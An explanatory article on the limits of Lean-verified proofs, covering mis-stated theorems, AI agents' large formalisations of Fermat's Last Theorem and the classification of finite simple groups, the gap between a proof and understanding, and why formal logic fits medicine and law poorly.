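### Whether the theorem says what it should

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone meant to prove. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

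```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well formed and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

People would notice that mistake because nobody could finish the proof. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone defined "simple group" so badly that nothing fitted the definition, any claim about all simple groups would be true, including the claim that they are all on the list. Lean would accept a proof of that claim in a few lines.

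A person who knows Lean can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a moment, and comparator confirmed that Anthropic's version matches the one in Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of most of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no larger family. In November 2026, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

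That is good evidence that the list leaves no group out, but not that every group on it belongs there. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the claim that every finite simple group is on it would be false, and the agents could not have proved it. The claim would still be true if the definition had added a group that doesn't belong.

The Lean code may also prove something other than the result in the paper it comes with. According to Xena, this is true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that have Lean code, or 13%. For example, the Lean code for the paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so the 13% doesn't measure how often results were mistranslated into Lean, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" might wrongly assume that the code proves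 the paper's main result.

### How the agents found the proof

A proof term is a justification trace, so it omits the search for the proof. Anthropic separately published excerpts from the agents' reasoning that show some of this search, including an exchange on the third day that doesn't appear in the finished proof. One agent was relying on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions, and another pointed out the error. The first agent worked through an example, agreed and gave up its planned route, but noted that the result it wanted might still be true.

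The excerpts are a small sample that Claude mostly chose, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in them. Like any chain of thought, they may also leave out what led an agent to an idea. Such omissions don't affect whether the theorem is true, but they matter to a mathematician who wants to learn how to find the next proof, or to a company that wants to know why its first attempts failed. Anthropic's early agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They did better with a shared graph that showed which statements depended on which, and therefore what to prove next.

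### Understanding why a theorem is true

A reader of a complete proof may still not know its main idea. Part of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on work by Barry Mazur, who published one relevant argument in 1977 and another in 1978. Hours after the agents had finished that part, a human reviewer's remark prompted Claude to work out which argument the proof followed. Although every step was already recorded, Claude had to read back through the statements to conclude that it was the 1977 one.

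Buzzard writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true, and as far as he can tell, the code faithfully follows the early literature. He was impressed that AI could do the translation at all. He still plans to create a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which differs from the one Anthropic used, and he doubts that Anthropic will do this for him. He found the web pages that Anthropic supplied easier to use than the Lean files for exploring the existing proof. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can understand.

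Human proofs can be just as hard to follow. As a graduate student in 1993, Buzzard attended the first of Wiles's three lectures, found it incomprehensible and skipped the other two.

Formal proofs can also help people understand an argument. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how a team led by Johan Commelin checked a proof by Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician who still had small doubts about it. The team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections. Scholze described Lean as an assistant in "navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". People wrote the code for that project, so they had to work through each part of the argument, which nobody has to do when agents write 43 million lines in 24 days.

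### Medicine, law and everyday judgement

The zoo proof works equally well if P is "the patient has a fever and a stiff neck", Q is "the patient has meningitis" and R is "the patient needs antibiotics". Lean would accept it, although many people with a fever and a stiff neck don't have meningitis, and viral meningitis doesn't respond to antibiotics. The proof shows only that R is true if the premises are. Most of the doubt in medicine is about the premises, whereas in mathematics the premises are a few axioms that nearly everyone accepts.

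One could add medical rules to Lean as axioms, but real rules have exceptions, which can make them contradict each other. For example, the rules "every patient with bacterial meningitis should get penicillin" and "no patient who is allergic to penicillin should get it" conflict when a patient with bacterial meningitis is allergic to penicillin. A doctor would choose another antibiotic. In standard logic, which Lean follows, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same two rules would yield a valid proof that the patient needs a leg amputated. Cyc, by contrast, treats most rules as true by default and weighs the arguments on each side.

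Probabilities help, but they don't chain together as implications do. Every patient on a children's ward is a patient in the hospital, and perhaps 90% of the hospital's patients are adults, but it doesn't follow that a patient on the children's ward is probably an adult. A valid conclusion requires knowing how often the second step holds among the cases the first step selected. If 90% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a drug helps 90% of the patients who have both the disease and those symptoms, then it helps at least 81% of patients with the symptoms. Lean can check that argument, but both 90% figures have to come from studies of patients.

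Legal concepts raise a different difficulty. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. A formal version needs a definition of "vehicle", and after that the rest of the argument may take a single step. Lawyers on opposite sides could each submit a definition and get a valid proof. The court would still have to resolve the original dispute by choosing between the definitions.

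Ordinary sentences must also be translated into formal language before Lean can check them. Consider the instruction "Do not give this drug to patients with kidney disease or diabetes who are over 65." It forbids giving the drug to a 50-year-old with kidney disease if the age limit applies only to diabetes, but not if the limit applies to both conditions. Both readings can be written in formal language, so choosing between them requires knowing what the instruction's author meant or what the drug does to kidneys.

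Translation mistakes are easier to catch in mathematics than in medicine. During the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false statements early. Other mistakes can surface later, when a proof gets stuck or a lemma turns out to be too weak for the next step. A mistranslated medical rule would be entered as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

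Automatic translation is unreliable even when the meanings are fixed. About a quarter of Berdoz and colleagues' logic-puzzle derivations contained errors. A medical or legal argument has no exact rules or known solution, so it would be harder to translate and check.

A formal version can still be useful as a list of what the conclusion depends on. A doctor who disagrees with the meningitis argument could find the exact axiom to dispute. Some practical questions are also precise enough for a full proof. Suppose a hospital limits a drug to 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 300 milligrams for a 20-kilogram child. Lean could verify that a dosing program never exceeds that limit for the weight entered. The proof doesn't cover whether that weight is correct, so it would still be valid if a nurse typed 200 instead of 20 and the program recommended 3,000 milligrams.
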